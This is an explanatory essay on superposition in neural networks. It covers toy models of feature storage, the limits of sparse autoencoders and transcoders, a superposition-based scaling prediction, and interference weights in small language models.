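Column *wᵢ* of *W* is the direction in which the network stores feature *i*, *b* is a learned offset, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance *Iᵢ*:

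L = average over inputs of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

When features are usually active, the network gives each of the *m* most important ones its own dimension and drops the rest. As features become rarer, it stores more of them in overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues put five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored the four most important as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, a network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

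A network with one dimension and two equally important features shows why rarity matters. It can store the features in opposite directions, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. If only one is active, the ReLU sets the other's negative reading to zero, and the reconstruction is perfect. Errors occur only when both are active, which happens with probability *p*², where *p* = 1 − *S* is the probability that a given feature is active. Dropping one feature instead causes an error whenever that feature is active, with probability *p*. For *p* = 0.1, sharing the dimension gives an average loss of about 0.003, and dropping a feature gives 0.031. Dropping one becomes better when *p* exceeds about 0.57, or 0.16 if the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks also switch abruptly between such solutions.

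### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues describe an equilateral triangle as the best arrangement for three equally important features in two dimensions. The directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −½. With no offset, the reading for the first feature before the ReLU is *x*₁ − *x*₂/2 − *x*₃/2, and the other two follow the same pattern.

| Features in the input | Features read back |
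|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it perfectly. When two are equally active, it outputs each at half its value, and when all three are equally active, it outputs zero for each. Elhage and colleagues also measure what share of a dimension each feature gets, by dividing the squared length of the feature's direction by the sum of that direction's squared overlaps with all the directions, including itself. Here each feature's share is 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, and the three shares add up to the two available dimensions.

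The network could instead store two features in opposite directions and give the third a dimension of its own. This also recovers any single feature perfectly, so for rare features the better choice depends on what happens when two are active at once. If active features always have the value 1, the triangle is better, with an average loss of about 1.5*p*² against 2*p*². If their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the original experiments, the alternative is better, with about 0.33*p*² against 0.38*p*². The best geometry therefore depends on a detail that Elhage and colleagues chose arbitrarily. They themselves suspected that the geometry was partly specific to their toy model.

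### What would have to match

Three quantities largely govern the toy model: the number of features per dimension, how often each feature is active, and the features' relative importance. All three are pure numbers, so the pi theorem cannot reduce them further, but they work somewhat like the dimensionless groups of a scale model. In experiments with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the total number of features hardly mattered once it far exceeded the number of dimensions. Doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features stored. A small toy network is therefore a good scale model of a larger one whose features are equally rare.

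Researchers can't check whether the toy model is also a good scale model of a frontier model, because the developer knows the frontier model's width but nobody knows how many features it has or how often each is active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the features of a trained network are usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate them from its activity or weights. They also can't measure a feature's importance until they have found it. Which features occur together matters too. The toy network stores features at right angles, if it can, when they tend to occur together, and lets them overlap when they rarely do.

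Elhage and colleagues relied on qualitative predictions to compare the toy model with real networks. The toy model produces some neurons with one function and others with several, as researchers had already seen in real networks. This is fairly weak evidence, because neurons with several functions can also arise without superposition. Elhage and colleagues thought superposition itself would probably carry over to real networks, but were much less sure about its geometry and how it develops in training.

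### Searching for the features

If large models do use superposition, their activity at any moment is a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Elhage and colleagues suggested searching for that list after training. The usual tool is now the sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild a network's activity *x* from a small number of active units:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The function σ keeps most entries of *f* at zero. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and *x̂* and, in most versions, also penalises active units. Each column of *W*₂ is then a candidate feature direction. The researcher chooses the number of units (the dictionary size), often dozens of times the width of the layer.

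Early sparse autoencoders trained on small transformers had units for DNA sequences and legal language, and researchers later trained autoencoders on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. For Claude 3 Sonnet, a larger autoencoder had units for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. We would expect this if the model stores a great many features. But researchers choose how many units an autoencoder has, so counting them doesn't reveal how many features the model has.

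In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough autoencoder would converge on one definitive list of units. They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 units. In the second smallest, 657 of the 1,536 units, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smallest. Adding such units to the smaller autoencoder generally improved its reconstructions, so it had been missing information.

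Larger dictionaries also contained combinations of simpler units. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six units, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine units, one for each combination, so that only one is active. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, although the network has only six features. When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by the first, it broke a unit for Albert Einstein into parts such as science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E.

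Leask and colleagues concluded that no dictionary size gives a list that is both complete and indivisible, though they studied only two language models and did not test the largest dictionaries. Their result isn't evidence against superposition itself, because the penalty could create these combinations even if the model had a fixed list of features. But it means researchers can't use autoencoders to fill in the toy model's missing ratios, because the number of units and how often each is active both change with the dictionary.

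### Features that are not single directions

In the toy model, every feature is one number along one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports exceptions in real models. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around one circle and the months around another. A circle needs two dimensions, and the paper argues that these circles can't be split into two independent features or two that never occur together. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that the models use the circles for tasks such as counting forward from a given day.

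An autoencoder tends to represent such a circle with many similar units spread around it, because a single unit can then approximate each point. Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping units with similar directions. They proposed that a model's activity is a sum of features that occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces and can each have a few dimensions. This revision keeps superposition but changes what researchers should count, since a dictionary could have dozens of units for what the model uses as one feature.

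### Would random directions do as well?

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data that satisfied the superposition hypothesis exactly. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and each autoencoder had the correct number of units. When some features were much more common than others, as in language, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore miss most of the features even when the superposition hypothesis is true.

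They then compared ordinary autoencoders for Gemma and Llama models with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting points. The restricted versions did almost as well on several standard tests. On how well short descriptions predicted when a unit would be active, they scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. On editing one fact about a subject without changing others, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

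These results are less damaging than they may sound, because "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so a direction could turn by up to 37 degrees and still count. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, but after such a turn it can have a similarity of 0.6 to that feature, so training can still make a large difference. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions, the editing score fell to around 0.6, and in one type of autoencoder the variance explained fell from 85% to 58%. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. The tests do seem too easy for a pass to show that a unit is one of the model's own features.

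### A prediction that needs no list of features

Some consequences of superposition don't depend on which features a model has. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a version of the toy model to predict how loss changes with the network's width, *m*. When the network stored only the most common features, this relationship depended on how quickly frequency fell from common features to rare ones, but when it stored all of them in overlapping directions, loss was roughly proportional to 1/*m* for a wide range of feature frequencies. Changing the average number of active features changed the size of the loss but not how it scaled with width.

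In a space of *m* dimensions, the squared cosines between a unit vector and *m* perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/*m*. Directions spread evenly through the space have the same average squared overlap with one another. Interference between features produces an error proportional to the squared overlap, so the loss from interference also falls as 1/*m*. This argument holds for any number of features, provided that there are many more features than dimensions and their frequencies are not too uneven. Researchers can therefore test it without knowing the ratios that a comparison with large models would otherwise require.

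Liu and colleagues treated each token in a model's vocabulary as a feature. A model may have more than 50,000 tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions, so the tokens' directions must overlap. In four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap between the tokens' output directions fell roughly as 1/*m*, where *m* is the model's width, or number of dimensions. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/*m* to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, and published results for the Chinchilla models gave an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width removes about 47% of that part of the loss, compared with the 50% that the toy model predicts.

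This is a rare case in which a toy network gave a roughly correct numerical prediction for models thousands of times larger. It's less clear that interference is the cause. An average squared overlap of 1/*m* is close to the minimum possible for so many directions, so it shows that the tokens are well spread out but not that their overlap causes the loss. The wider models were also deeper, and Liu and colleagues had to assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. Another theory predicts the same exponent when many parts of a network do the same task and their independent errors average out, though Liu and colleagues think it mainly applies to networks with more capacity than their task needs.

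The prediction may also be less useful for frontier models. Developers seem to have scaled models from 70 to 700 billion parameters mostly by adding layers, so Liu and colleagues expect limits on processing to matter more at that scale than limits on storage.

### Interference between weights

Overlapping directions should also create misleading connections. When one component writes to the residual stream and a later one reads from it, multiplying the matrices between them gives a "virtual weight", the direct effect of the first on the second. If their directions happen to overlap, this weight can be large even though the connection is useless or harmful. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studied such connections in a toy network trained to imitate a known, sparser one. In that network, a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the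 intended circuit.

Anthropic researchers then looked for interference weights in a real but tiny language model (Turner, Wu and Batson, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026). It had one layer, 2.9 million parameters and 256 dimensions for a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. To complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to follow "IN" with "E". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The connection can therefore only make predictions worse, and it persists because other parts of the model outweigh it.

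This is better evidence of superposition than a dictionary of interpretable units. Both ends of the connection are tokens, so nobody had to extract features first, and the interference can't come from the extraction method. To study the rest of the model, Turner and colleagues replaced its MLP with a transcoder and estimated how much each virtual weight affected the output. Removing the least influential 70% of these weights raised the loss by only about 0.01.

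But removing interference still left a complicated network. Writing out the connections between all the units had turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Roughly half of a random sample of these weights reduced the loss on average, which suggests that tens of millions of useful connections remain even in this one-layer model. Turner and colleagues suspect that different units would give a simpler description of the model.

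Their measurements require too much computation in frontier models. Anthropic researchers had earlier found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku connect features that were never active together across millions of tokens. They suggested that these weights were also interference but had no direct test of this.

### A language model with known units

*Sparse Transformer* narrows the gap between the toy model and large models by building a language model whose units researchers know in advance. The model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute for any token, so the MLP's output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors, as in the superposition hypothesis. Weight-sparse training, by contrast, limits the connections between neurons rather than the number of active neurons.

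The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. One responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story. A language model given a short description of a neuron was 87% accurate at predicting whether a passage would activate it, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary network with the same loss.

In the middle-layer comparison mentioned in the first section, a transcoder recovered the known directions better than a sparse autoencoder did (an average cosine similarity of 0.709 against 0.465). Both had 8,192 units with eight active, matching the real MLP. The experimenters compared each neuron's output vector with the most similar direction in each dictionary. The transcoder also did better when they allowed four or 16 active units or limited activity in two other ways.

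They also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, which had eight times as many. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with a typical dense neuron. One dense neuron mixed words for body parts, verbs after "they", words such as "again" after "together", and expressions of time. The dense layer represented each sparse neuron mostly with about 20 of its own neurons.

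The experiment supports the claim that compressing many features into fewer neurons produces mixed neurons, and it uses features learned from real text instead of invented ones. But the dense layer learned by copying a sparse layer, so it had to represent the sparse layer's features. Ordinary language models learn directly from text, and the experiment doesn't show that they are compressed versions of a sparse network.

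### Does the ranking carry over?

There is good reason to expect transcoders to do better elsewhere. Many different sets of directions can rebuild the same output, but fewer can also predict from the MLP's input when each direction should appear. The sparse model should also have been an easy case for the autoencoder, because every output was a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list.

However, the testbed also suits transcoders unusually well, because a transcoder and the MLP it has to reproduce are both wide layers with few active units. Changing the number of active units or how they are selected makes the match less exact, but the two remain the same kind of network. An ordinary MLP has no such hidden list of neurons to recover. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's measurements on ordinary models, many transcoder features changed with the random starting weights, so a transcoder can fit an ordinary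 model well without finding a unique set of units.

The comparison also covers only the output of an MLP, but researchers often train autoencoders on the residual stream. A transcoder for one MLP doesn't reconstruct the residual stream, so its higher score is no reason to replace an autoencoder there.

Results can fail to carry over even between two testbeds. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data with equally common features, an autoencoder that kept a fixed number of units active recovered 99.9% of the features. The same type of autoencoder reached an average similarity of only 0.465 in the sparse language model, although in both cases it had the correct number of units and the correct number active. The artificial features were also independent of one another, whereas features learned from stories are neither independent nor equally common. Someone who relied on the artificial data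 would have greatly overestimated how well the autoencoder works on language.

The dense copy of the sparse layer offers a harder test of the ranking. Its neurons mix many features, as neurons in ordinary models do, but researchers still know the sparse neurons it was trained to imitate. They could train an autoencoder and a transcoder on the dense layer and compare how many of the original neurons each recovers. If the transcoder no longer recovered more, its success on the sparse layer would probably have come from sharing that layer's design. If it still recovered more, the ranking would at least hold under the kind of mixing that makes large models hard to interpret.
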